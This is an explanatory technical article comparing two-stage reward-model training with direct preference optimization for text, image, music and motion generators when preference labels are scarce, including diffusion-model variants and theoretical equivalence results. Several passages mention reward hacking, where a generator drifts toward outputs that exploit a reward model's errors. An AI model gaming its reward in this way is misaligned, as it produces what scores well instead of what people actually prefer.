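# Reward models versus direct preference optimization when preference data are scarce

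## What are the two ways of training a generator on preferences?

A generative model, or generator, produces text, images, sound or some other output in response to a prompt. Its developers first train it on many existing examples. Many developers then use preference training, which trains the generator further on people's judgements of its outputs so that it produces more of what people like. There are two main ways to do this. One is to train a separate model to predict the judgements, and then adjust the generator until its outputs earn high scores from that model. The other is to adjust the generator directly on the judgements, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method of this kind.

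Preference training became standard with chatbots and has since spread to other generators. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (Han, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) sorts text-prompted generators into six kinds by what they produce (text, images, music, video, human motion and 3D objects) and treats preference training as one of four techniques that developers have adapted across them. But a developer can download several hundred thousand preference judgements for images and may have only two thousand for animated human motion. When judgements are that scarce, it matters a good deal which training method makes better use of each one.

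### Preference pairs and rewards

Judging is usually easier than making. A new recording of a backflip takes a performer and a motion-capture system, whereas a person with no training can say which of two animated backflips looks better. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Text-to-Motion Generation with Human Preference*, started from this asymmetry. (In the event they used six computer-science graduate students, because agreement between labellers turned out to depend on some experience with generative models.)

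Developers also tend to ask people to compare two outputs rather than score one out of ten. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that in music, rating scales drift from one session to the next and differ between people, while choosing between two clips requires no shared scale.

Given a prompt x, the generator assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y. Much of the literature calls the generator the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The reference model, π₀, is a frozen copy of the generator from before preference training. A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt, with a label showing which one a judge preferred.

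Both methods need a rule that connects such labels to something trainable, and both usually take the same one. They assume that every output has a hidden score, its reward r(x,y), and that a judge picks the output with the higher reward more often than not. The Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry, fixes how often:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

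Here σ is the logistic function. If the two rewards are equal, each output has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward output a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because the predictions depend only on the gap, adding 10 to the reward of every output for a given prompt changes none of them, and DPO relies on this fact.

The model reduces everything a judge might care about to one number, and it treats disagreement between judges as noise around that number, even though they may have different tastes.

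### The two-stage method

Most papers call the two-stage method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *MusicRL*, for example, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) put a music generator, MusicLM, on a public website. Each prompt produced two 20-second clips, and the user could award a trophy to one. The researchers gave no instructions about what to listen for because they wanted to capture overall taste. After discarding cases in which the user had not played both clips, they had 300,000 preference pairs.

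The first stage fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single score. For each pair, with y₁ the preferred output, training lowers the logistic loss:

−log σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)).

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred output 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. Minimizing the average loss over all the pairs is the standard maximum-likelihood fit of the Bradley–Terry model. Developers seldom train the reward model from scratch. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), those working on language models often start with a copy of the generator and add a final layer that outputs one number. Cideron and colleagues also had to start from an existing model, MusicLM, because in early trials a reward model trained from scratch predicted the users' choices no better than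 chance. Their final reward model, trained on 285,000 pairs, predicted the users' choices correctly for 60% of the remaining 15,000, which is as often as the team themselves agreed with the users when they listened to 156 of the comparisons.

In the second stage, the labels are no longer needed. The generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the generator to maximise

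average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the generator's own outputs. The coefficient β sets how strongly the generator is penalised for moving away from the reference model. The reward model was trained only on certain kinds of output and may be badly wrong about others, so a generator trained to score highly can drift towards outputs that exploit those errors (reward hacking). The penalty limits this drift and also helps to stop the generator from collapsing onto a few high-scoring outputs.

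Since the generator draws its outputs at random, piece by piece, developers cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to its parameters, so they generally use reinforcement learning. Two common algorithms are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO compares the reward of each sampled output with the prediction of a second trained network, the value function, and makes better-than-expected outputs more likely and worse ones less likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced its clipped objective, which removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set fraction in one update. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which saves memory and computation by dropping the value function and comparing each output's reward with the average for a group of outputs to the same prompt.

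Cideron and colleagues used REINFORCE, an older relative of these methods, with a KL penalty. The second stage used only written prompts, many of them machine-generated descriptions of songs, and needed no further human input. After 5,000 training steps, raters preferred the new model's music to the original model's in 74% of comparisons, excluding ties.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO does away with the second stage by solving it on paper. The second stage searches for the generator with the best balance between reward and KL penalty, and there is a formula for that generator. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average, over the generator's outputs, of

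r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise, the average of

log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] − r(x,y)/β = log [π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β))].

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution. It is the reference model with extra weight on high-reward outputs, except that the values do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z(x), and divide by it. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between the generator and this reweighted distribution, minus log Z(x). The generator has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best generator is

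π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

With a small β, the best generator almost always produces the preferred output, even when the preference is mild. For example, a prompt might have only two possible outputs, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards that differ by 1. With β = 1, the best generator produces the better output 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of the better output are e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1.

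The formula is of little direct use, because Z(x) is a sum over every output that the generator could possibly produce. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Read this way, the equation gives the reward for which a particular generator would be the best one. The awkward term is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two outputs to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Putting what remains into the logistic loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

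−log σ( β log [π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)] ).

Everything in this expression is a probability under the generator or the reference model. Training goes through the stored pairs and lowers the loss by ordinary gradient descent, with no reward model and no sampling. Lambert points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that developers can even compute the reference model's probabilities once, in advance. For a text generator, the log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, or word fragments. This value can't be computed exactly for diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in many small steps, so their version of DPO uses an approximation.

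Suppose that, partway through training, the log-ratio log [π/π₀] is +0.5 for the preferred output of a pair and −0.5 for the other. The generator is then about 1.65 times as likely as the reference model to produce the preferred output, and about 0.61 times as likely to produce the other. With β = 0.1, the terms in the loss are +0.05 and −0.05, a margin of 0.1. Since σ(0.1) = 0.525, the loss is −log 0.525, or about 0.644. This is only slightly below the loss before training, when both log-ratios were zero and the loss was log 2, or about 0.693. For the generator to imply a 73% preference, the gap between the log-ratios would have to grow from 1 to 10, which is again a factor of about 22,000 between the two probability ratios.

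The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the other. Its weight for each pair is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.475 in the example, 0.95 at a margin of −3 (wrong order), and 0.05 at a margin of 3 (right order). Pairs still in the wrong order therefore affect training most. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

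The quantity β log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], called the implicit reward, is a full reward function. One can compute it for any output, including outputs outside the training data, and use it to rank them. Lambert remarks that people often miss that DPO does fit a reward model, which is the same network as the generator. Rafailov and colleagues also proved, under mild assumptions, that this form loses no generality, because every reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model matches the implicit reward of some distribution, up to a constant for each prompt. The proof does not show that a particular neural network can represent that distribution.

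### What counts as scarce

The largest collections of preferences come from services with many users. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) describes a web application that logged which of two images its visitors preferred, and the second version of its data set is now a common training set for image generators. The MusicLM data were collected in a similar way and remain private. A review, *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), calls them the largest known set of music preferences.

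Developers without many users have to pay for preference labels. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) spent two months collecting image rankings from trained annotators. *DRAGON* (2025), which presents a method for tuning music generators, found open preference data for music extremely rare and recruited 63 raters to score each piece from 1 to 5. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had music experts rank songs in groups of four and kept only the pair with the widest gap in quality from each group, so its roughly 2,000 pairs required about 8,000 generated songs.

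For Pick-a-Pic v2, the table gives the count by He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, who left out ties.

| Data | Output | Human labels | Prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | images | 851,293 pairs | 58,960 | He and colleagues |
| MusicLM users | music | 300,000 pairs | about 300,000 | Cideron and colleagues |
| Anthropic Helpful and Harmless | chatbot replies | about 170,000 pairs | one dialogue per pair | Rafailov and colleagues |
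| ImageReward | images | 136,892 pairs | 8,878 | Xu and colleagues |
| Four open music sets, pooled | music | about 22,000 pairs | varies by set | Kim and colleagues |
| Dynamo Music Aesthetics | music | 2,301 ratings | 800 | *DRAGON* |
| MotionGPT outputs | human motion | 2,216 pairs | one per pair | Sheng and colleagues |
| StepAudio 3 Music | songs | about 2,000 pairs | about 500 | Feng and colleagues |

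Sheng and colleagues report 3,528 annotated motion pairs, but their labellers skipped 1,312 of them, typically because neither animation was a reasonable attempt at the prompt. Of the 2,216 pairs with a preference, labellers marked the difference as negligible or uncertain in 116.

There is no agreed threshold for scarcity. He et al. describe 50,000 image pairs as minimal human feedback because that is about 6% of what others use, but it is more than twenty times the amount of motion data in the table. A more useful test is whether more labels of the same kind would still clearly improve the result. By that test, the ImageReward data are not very scarce, at least for fitting a reward model. When Xu et al. increased the number of training prompts from about 1,000 to about 8,000, accuracy rose only from 63.1% to 65.1%, close to the 65.3% rate at which their annotators agreed with one another.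 In practice, people worry about scarcity when they have anywhere from a few hundred to a few tens of thousands of labels, and around 2,000 is typical for a specialised generator.

Preference data can include many labels but few prompts. ImageReward has about 15 pairs per prompt, because a ranking of nine images yields up to 36 pairs. Those 36 pairs all come from one person's ordering of the same nine images, so they carry much less information than 36 separate judgements on 36 prompts. The StepAudio song data have few labels and even fewer prompts, although each prompt has four variants of caption and lyrics.

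Data can also have narrow coverage, meaning that the labelled outputs do not resemble what the trained generator will produce. Pick-a-Pic v2 is an example, despite containing 851,000 judgements. According to *FestDPO* (2026), its images come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL, all several years old. A developer who uses it to train a current model is relying on judgements of pictures that the model might never make. Kim and colleagues see the same problem in music, where a reward model may score everything from a newly released generator too high or too low.

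Labels also differ in reliability. In the motion study, labellers agreed on 42 of 50 test pairs, or 84%. Agreement among the MusicLM users was near 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, so it takes many more of their labels to establish the same fact.

### The same pairs and the same loss

The two methods look almost identical. The reward model minimises −log σ of the difference between two rewards, and DPO minimises the same loss with implicit rewards. Both use maximum likelihood on the same pairs, under the same Bradley–Terry assumption. Both also include the KL penalty, which is explicit in the second stage of the reward-model method and enters DPO through β and the reference model. It is therefore not obvious why one method should need more data than the other.

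Two differences between the methods might explain a gap in their performance. First, they fit different kinds of function. A reward model can be any network that outputs a number, whereas DPO's score has to be the log-ratio of two generators' probabilities, and a pattern that is simple in one form may be complicated in the other. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) build their theory on this difference in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. Second, a fitted reward model scores thousands of new outputs to prompts that nobody labelled, while standard DPO trains only on the stored pairs. The extra scores give the two-stage method more to learn from, but only if they are right, and a reward model fitted to 2,000 pairs may well be wrong about outputs unlike those in its training data.

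These considerations favor different methods, and researchers have reached opposite conclusions. Shi and colleagues conclude that fitting a separate reward model takes less data than DPO, based on a proof about a simplified task and experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 text pairs. Sheng and colleagues recommend DPO, after finding that with their 2,216 motion pairs the reward model overfitted and reinforcement learning became unstable.

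## How are they applied to image, motion and sound generators?

Whether these formulas carry over to other media depends on how a generator builds its output. Some generators of images, motion and sound work much like language models. An encoder turns each training example into a sequence of discrete tokens, which stand for image patches, moments of movement or snippets of audio, and the generator learns to predict the tokens one after another. These autoregressive generators include MusicLM and MotionGPT, which produced the animations in Sheng and colleagues' study. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the song generators SongGen, YuE and LeVo as further examples. The log-probability of an output is still a sum over its tokens, so developers can use PPO, GRPO or the DPO loss unchanged.

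Many other generators, including WanSong and most current image generators, are diffusion or flow models. The probability of a finished output is hard to compute for these models, but the DPO loss and the usual reinforcement learning algorithms both depend on it. DPO and the second stage of the two-stage method therefore have to be changed. The first stage does not, because a reward model scores only finished outputs.

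### How a diffusion or flow model generates

To train a diffusion model, developers mix varying amounts of random noise into real examples, and the network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To generate, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over tens or hundreds of steps. At each step the network predicts a slightly cleaner version, and the sampler adds a little random noise to it. A flow model learns which direction leads from noise to data and follows it, usually with no randomness after the starting noise. In a diffusion model, the probability of any single step is easy to compute because the next version has a normal distribution around the network's prediction. But the probability of the final image is an integral over all the sequences of steps that could have produced it, and that integral has no known formula. In a flow model only one path leads to each image,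 but computing the image's probability requires tracking how far the flow stretches or squeezes the space around that path at every step, which takes a lot of computation.

Below, x is the prompt, y is the finished output, and zₜ is the noisy version of y with t denoising steps left.

### Policy gradients over denoising steps

The individual steps have known probabilities, so reinforcement learning can work on those instead. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) and *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) independently proposed this in May 2023. The method in the first paper is called DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization).

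Both treat generation as a series of decisions. At each step the generator has the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and its action is to produce the next, slightly cleaner one. The reward is zero until the last step, when the reward model scores the finished image. If the network's prediction for a step is μ and the random perturbation has standard deviation s, the log-probability of the action is

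log π(zₜ₋₁|zₜ,x) = −‖zₜ₋₁ − μ‖² / (2s²) + constant.

The policy gradient is then the average, over generated images, of

r(x,y) · Σₜ ∇ log π(zₜ₋₁|zₜ,x).

Raising the log-probability of an action moves the prediction μ towards the randomly drawn version. When an image scores well, the update therefore reinforces every random deviation made while generating it, and does so more strongly for higher scores. Some of those deviations had nothing to do with the score, and only averaging over many images removes their influence. This basic form allows one update per batch of fresh images. Black and colleagues also give a version that makes several updates from one batch. It reweights each step by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, with clipping as in PPO.

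DDPO needs only a number for each finished image, so the reward can be a black box. Black and colleagues rewarded small file size after JPEG compression, which is hard to describe in a prompt or differentiate. They also used a predictor of aesthetic quality trained on 176,000 human ratings. Their third reward required no new human labels, because a vision-language model described the generated image and the score was the similarity between that description and the prompt.

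DPOK adds the KL penalty. Ideally the penalty would compare the new and old distributions of finished images, but no one can compute the probabilities this requires. Fan and colleagues prove that the divergence between finished images is at most the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, and they penalise that sum. Each step compares two normal distributions with the same spread s, so its KL divergence is ‖μ − μ₀‖²/(2s²), where μ and μ₀ are the new and reference models' predictions. Because the sum is an upper bound, this penalty is stricter than the ideal one and would still penalise a generator that reached the same images through different intermediate steps.

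Flow models posed a further problem, because a deterministic generator takes no random actions that training could reinforce. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, restore the randomness. They convert the sampler into a random one that has the same distribution of images at every noise level. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) gives a compact form of the new step:

random step = deterministic step − (s²/2t) · ε̂ + s · ε.

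Here t is the noise level (from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise), ε̂ is the model's estimate of the noise still in the image, and ε is fresh random noise. The sampler removes slightly more noise than usual and then adds some back. Each step now has a normal distribution, so its probability and KL penalty are again easy to compute.

Liu and colleagues then apply GRPO. The generator produces a group of images for each prompt, and each image's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four images score 1.0, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.4, the mean is 1.2, the standard deviation is 0.14, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Only differences within the group matter, which suits a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose scores have no fixed zero. But dividing by the standard deviation also makes the generator train as hard on small differences as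 on large ones. Scores of 1.20, 1.21, 1.21 and 1.22 would give the same advantages, although a difference of 0.01 may not be meaningful when the reward model learned from a couple of thousand pairs.

The images must come from the current generator, or a very recent version of it, so sampling dominates the cost. Liu and colleagues found that they could generate training images in 10 steps while keeping the usual 40 for actual use. The 10-step images are worse, but comparing them is still informative. Later variants reduce the cost in other ways or refine the credit given to each step:

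- *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), which brings the method to sound by training a model that cleans up recorded speech, samples randomly only in a window of early steps and trains only on those.
- *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses samples from older versions of the generator and corrects for the mismatch.
- *Neighbor GRPO* avoids the conversion to a random sampler altogether.
- *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) addresses the fact that standard GRPO gives every step of a path the same advantage.

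Two of the three rewards in the Flow-GRPO experiments are simple rules. If the prompt asks for three objects and the image contains two, the counting reward is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. When the prompt specifies the text on a sign, the other reward depends on how many characters are wrong. Where such a rule exists, scarce preference data don't matter because no preference labels are needed. The third reward, PickScore, is a reward model trained on a large collection of human comparisons, because no rule captures overall appeal.

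### Passing the reward's gradient back

A reward model is usually a neural network, so one can calculate how small changes to the image would affect its score. Policy gradients do not use this information. An alternative is to pass the gradient of the score back through the image and into the generator's parameters, so that training uses information about how to change the image as well as how good it was.

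In principle the gradient could run back through every denoising step. Fan and colleagues rejected this for large image models because training would have to keep the intermediate results of the whole chain in memory, and because the gradient can become numerically unstable over so many steps. Xu and colleagues shortened the chain in their method, reward feedback learning (ReFL), which works as follows:

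1. Start from noise and denoise as usual, without recording anything for the gradient, up to a randomly chosen step between the 30th and the 40th of 40.
2. Take one more step, this time recording the computation.
3. Jump from there straight to a prediction of the finished image.
4. Score the prediction with the reward model, and pass the gradient back through the single recorded step.

Training is restricted to late steps because the reward model was trained on finished images. Predicting the final image directly from an early step gives a blurry result, and the reward model cannot distinguish a promising blur from an unpromising one. When Xu and colleagues scored such predictions throughout the process, every image scored poorly up to about step 15. Good images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and the scores were generally distinguishable only after step 30. Always using the last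 step would give the clearest scores, but it made training very unstable and the results were bad, so the step is chosen at random from the late ones.

ReFL has no KL penalty. To prevent rapid overfitting, Xu and colleagues reduced the reward's weight and mixed in the original training loss on captioned images, so a developer also needs such images.

By the last quarter of the process the layout of an image is largely settled, and ReFL mostly adjusts what remains. Chen and colleagues, who used it on songs, report that it favours fine detail over global structure and is more open to reward hacking than DPO. (They ran DPO first and ReFL second.)

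ReFL also requires much more of the reward model than DDPO does. The model must be differentiable, fit in memory alongside the generator, and have a gradient that points towards better images. The last requirement is the hardest to meet with few labels. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image contains 786,432 numbers, and a few thousand pairs can establish how people respond to changes in only a tiny part of that space. Elsewhere the gradient depends on what the network learned before it was trained on preferences. A reward model might rank finished images quite well and still have a misleading gradient. ReFL follows the gradient directly towards the reward model's errors, whereas policy gradients can reinforce an error only after the generator happens to produce an image that the reward model scores wrongly.

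### Diffusion-DPO

Wallace and colleagues proposed the standard adaptation of DPO, Diffusion-DPO, in November 2023. The DPO loss uses the ratio of an image's probability under the generator to its probability under the reference model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the full derivation, which takes four steps to replace this ratio with a computable quantity.

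The first is to work with paths instead of images. A path is the entire sequence from starting noise to finished image, and its probability is a product of known step probabilities. If the KL penalty applies to paths, the algebra from the text case goes through again, and each path has an implicit reward of β times the log-ratio of its probabilities, plus a constant that cancels. Both generators draw their starting noise from the same distribution, so the log-ratio is a sum over steps:

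log [π(path|x)/π₀(path|x)] = Σₜ log [π(zₜ₋₁|zₜ,x)/π₀(zₜ₋₁|zₜ,x)].

Δₜ is the preferred image's term at step t minus the other image's term. If both paths were known, the loss for the pair would be −log σ(β Σₜ Δₜ).

However, preference data contain only finished images, so Diffusion-DPO defines the reward of an image as the average reward over all the paths that could have led to it. Sampling those paths exactly is also intractable, so the method instead adds noise to the finished image, as in ordinary training, and treats the result as a point on a plausible path.

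The third move deals with the averages, which are still inside the logistic loss. The function −log σ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, and for any such function Jensen's inequality holds: the value at the average is never more than the average of the values. Training can therefore minimise the average loss over random draws, which is an upper bound on the intended loss. The sum over steps gives way to the same argument. With T steps, the sum is T times the average term, so

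−log σ(β Σₜ Δₜ) ≤ average over t of −log σ(βT Δₜ).

A single randomly chosen step per pair is now enough.

Finally, each step's probability depends on how well the network predicts the noise. Take a noisy version of the preferred image and let dʷ be the reference model's squared error in predicting the added noise minus the generator's squared error. A positive dʷ means that the generator does better than the reference model. Let dˡ be the same quantity for the other image. The log-ratios reduce to these differences in error, and the loss becomes

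−log σ( βTω · (dʷ − dˡ) ),

where ω is a positive weight that may vary with the noise level. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, note that developers often treat the weight as a constant. (Lai and colleagues go one step further and drop the −log σ from their final formula. Without it, the loss has no lower limit, and pairs already in the right order count as much as pairs in the wrong one.)

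So training on a pair takes four predictions, one by each network on each noisy image. It doesn't require a reward model, and the generator never has to produce an image. The same formula works for a song or an animation if the generator was trained to remove noise.

Suppose β is 5,000 and the constants T and ω are folded into a factor of one half, so that the multiplier is β/2 = 2,500. On some noisy version of a pair, the generator's squared error is 0.0002 lower than the reference model's for the preferred image and 0.0002 higher for the other. The margin is

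2,500 × (0.0002 + 0.0002) = 1.

The generator therefore implies a 73% chance that a judge prefers the first image, and the loss is 0.31, down from 0.69 before training. The changes in error are very small. If the error is averaged over all the values in the image, a network that always predicted zero noise would have an error of about 1. Because the changes are so small, β is much larger here than the 0.1 common for text, and the two values are not comparable.

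The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in error on the two images. If the generator's error rose by 0.0001 on the preferred image and by 0.0005 on the other, the margin would still be 1, even though the generator had become worse at both. Chen and colleagues make a related complaint about DPO on songs, that a pairwise loss cannot push each of the two samples precisely in a better direction.

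### D3PO

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, proposed a different solution, D3PO, at almost the same time as Diffusion-DPO. D3PO keeps the actual sequence of steps by which the generator made each image and applies the DPO loss to each step separately, comparing the step's probability under the generator and the reference model. This assumes that if people prefer one finished image, every step that produced it was better than the corresponding step for the other image. Yang and colleagues treated the steps separately because they estimated that a gradient through all 20 to 50 steps at once would take more than 100 gigabytes of memory, even when training only a small set of added parameters.

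The method multiplies the number of training terms by T, which the paper describes as multiplying the use of each segment of data. But all T terms share one human judgement, which may mean very little for the earliest steps, when both images are almost pure noise.

D3PO also needs labels on the generator's own outputs, because it needs their denoising paths. A developer therefore cannot use an existing collection such as Pick-a-Pic, which contains only finished images from other models. But the labels do cover what the generator currently produces. To improve how well images matched their prompts, Yang and colleagues collected judgements on 4,000 new pairs in each of 10 rounds, 40,000 pairs in total. They needed less labelling for the narrower aim of reducing deformed hands. In each of five rounds, they sorted 1,000 images into deformed and normal, and counted every normal image as preferred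 to every deformed one.

### Noisy signals from few pairs

The DPO loss for a pair can be computed exactly for a text generator. For a diffusion model, each visit to a pair estimates the loss from one random noise level and one random draw of noise, so the margin can vary a lot between visits. Suppose one draw gives a margin of 1 and the next gives −0.5. The average margin is 0.25, so the generator ranks the pair correctly, but the second update is computed as if it had ranked the pair incorrectly. Even ranking two images by their implicit reward requires averaging over many draws.

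Diffusion-DPO does not necessarily need more pairs, because extra noise draws require more computing time but no more labels. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) uses a batch size of 2,048 pairs. On the 851,000 pairs of Pick-a-Pic v2, 400 updates at that batch size amount to slightly less than one pass, so the generator is trained on almost every pair at a single noise level. On 2,000 pairs, the same 400 updates would use each pair about 400 times, so the randomness in any one pair's margin would largely average out.

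Developers can also reduce this variation directly. Lai and colleagues add the same noise to both images, so that some of the variation cancels in the difference. Another way is to average several draws before applying the logistic function. Diffusion models for text, which fill in masked words instead of removing noise, have a similar problem. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for them called VRPO, which allocates a fixed number of draws and correlates them so that their errors partly cancel.

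Visiting each pair more often does not remove the gap between the bound and the intended loss. With margins of 1 and −0.5, the average loss is 0.64, while the loss at the average margin is 0.58. Minimising the average loss favours similar margins at all noise levels, which people's preferences do not require. The difference between two images may be visible only at some levels. For example, people may prefer one portrait because the other has six fingers. Heavy noise hides the fingers, so an update at that level can only act on other differences, such as background colour. These accidental differences tend to cancel over hundreds of thousands of pairs, but many will not over 2,000, and 400 visits to each pair give the generator ample opportunity to memorise them.

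Jiang and colleagues show this kind of overfitting in a simple experiment. They trained a small diffusion model on points from eight clusters in a plane, labelled four of the clusters as good, and applied Diffusion-DPO to random pairs. The model's distribution deviated from the ideal one, and with longer training it collapsed onto part of the good region.

A reward model avoids the random noise levels because it scores the finished image in a single pass, so its loss for each pair is exact. The second stage of the two-stage method involves plenty of randomness, but the remedy there too is to generate more images rather than collect more labels. Both methods risk memorising the training data. Xu and colleagues' reward model overfitted quickly even with about 137,000 pairs, and they had to freeze part of the network to improve it.

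## Would the two methods agree if preference data were unlimited?

With unlimited preference data, the two methods would in theory agree exactly under some fairly strict conditions. When those conditions fail, the methods may still differ, and which one performs better depends largely on whether the reward model or the generator is too limited for its task.

### When the two methods produce the same generator

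Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that the two-stage method and DPO produce the same generator if three conditions hold:

- The reward model and DPO's implicit reward can express exactly the same set of reward functions.
- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.
- Of all possible generators, the one with the lowest DPO loss is one that the network can represent.

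Both methods minimise the same logistic loss on the same pairs, so if they search the same set of reward functions, they find the same one. The second stage of the reward-model method then trains a generator to be as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/β). Because the reward is the implicit reward of DPO's generator, this reweighted distribution is DPO's generator. The divergence can therefore be brought to zero, and the second stage produces the same generator as DPO.

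This follows because, in maximum likelihood estimation, relabelling the candidates doesn't change which of them fits best. If a coin lands heads 7 times out of 10, one person may estimate the probability of heads (0.7) and another the odds (7 to 3), but both estimates describe the same coin. DPO labels each reward function by the generator that would be best for it, which leaves the candidates and their fit to the data unchanged.

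The proof does not require a lot of data, so the theorem applies to 50 pairs as well as to 50 million, and to narrow coverage as well as broad. Swamy and colleagues add that the second stage cannot create information about people's preferences. The reward model comes from the labelled pairs, so its scores for new outputs contain no information about preferences that was not already in those pairs.

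The number of labels does matter in one respect, because the proof assumes that a best fit exists. Most data sets have one label per pair. A flexible network may be able to rank every pair as labelled, and it can then keep lowering the loss forever by widening the gaps between rewards. The two methods then have no optimum to share, and the result depends on when training stops. Repeated labels solve this. If 73% of judges prefer one output, the loss on that pair is lowest at a reward gap of 1.

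### When one of the networks is too limited

Shi and colleagues kept the unlimited labels and exact training but dropped the assumption that both networks are flexible enough. A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the true reward, and a generator is misspecified if no setting gives the best generator. They judge each method by its generator's average true reward minus the KL penalty, and they find four cases:

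| | Reward model adequate | Reward model too limited |
|---|---|---|
| **Generator adequate** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| **Generator too limited** | The two-stage method is at least as good | Either may win |

With unlimited preference data, the two methods would agree if both networks can represent the true reward. The true reward predicts every preference probability correctly, so no other function has a lower loss. The reward model therefore learns the true reward, and so does the implicit reward in direct preference optimization, which means the policy that defines it is the best one.

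If the generator is too limited but the reward model is not, the two-stage method still learns the true reward and then picks the best generator its network can represent. DPO picks the generator whose implicit reward best predicts people's choices. When no available generator predicts all of those choices, the one that predicts them best may not produce the best outputs.

Shi and colleagues prove this with a small example. There are three possible responses, A, B and C. A and B have a reward of 12, C has a reward of 0, β is 1, and the reference model produces each response a third of the time. The generator has one adjustable number, x, between −4 and 4, and it produces A, B and C in proportion to exp(x/2), exp(−x/2) and 1. It can therefore make A more likely only by making B less likely. DPO leaves it at x = 0:

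- People choose A and B equally often, which favours x = 0.
- They nearly always choose A over C, which favours a higher x.
- They nearly always choose B over C, which favours a lower x by the same amount.

The two-stage method moves x to 4 or, equally well, to −4. At x = 4 the generator produces A 87% of the time and C only 12% of the time, which raises the average reward from 8 to 10.6, with a KL penalty of 0.66. This generator misrepresents people's tastes, because its implicit reward puts A far above B when the two are equally good. But concentrating on one of them does no harm, and it is the only way this generator can avoid C, the bad response.

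Online DPO, which trains on newly labelled pairs drawn from the current generator, does not remove the difference between the methods. Shi and colleagues tried it in this example with PILAF, a sampling scheme that draws some of the pairs from exaggerated and toned-down versions of the current generator, and it also returned to x = 0. New comparisons of A and B still come out even, so training on them reverses any shift towards one of the two.

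DPO does better if the restriction applies to the reward model instead. Suppose the reward model can only give C the average of its scores for A and B, while the generator can represent any distribution. The best fit gives all three the same score. The second stage then has no differences in reward to optimize, so it leaves the generator unchanged. DPO has no separate reward model, so the restriction doesn't affect it, and it reaches the optimum, at which the generator almost never produces C.

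When both networks are too limited, the two methods still agree if the networks can express the same rewards, because both methods then fit the same flawed function. Online DPO can do better than either. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 24, 12 and 0, and x again runs from −4 to 4. Ordinary DPO stops at about x = 1.5 because people's preference for B over C favours a lower x, and the generator then produces A 59% of the time. Online DPO goes to x = 4, where the generator produces A 87% of the time. As the generator concentrates on A, it rarely draws a pair of B and C, so that comparison loses its influence.

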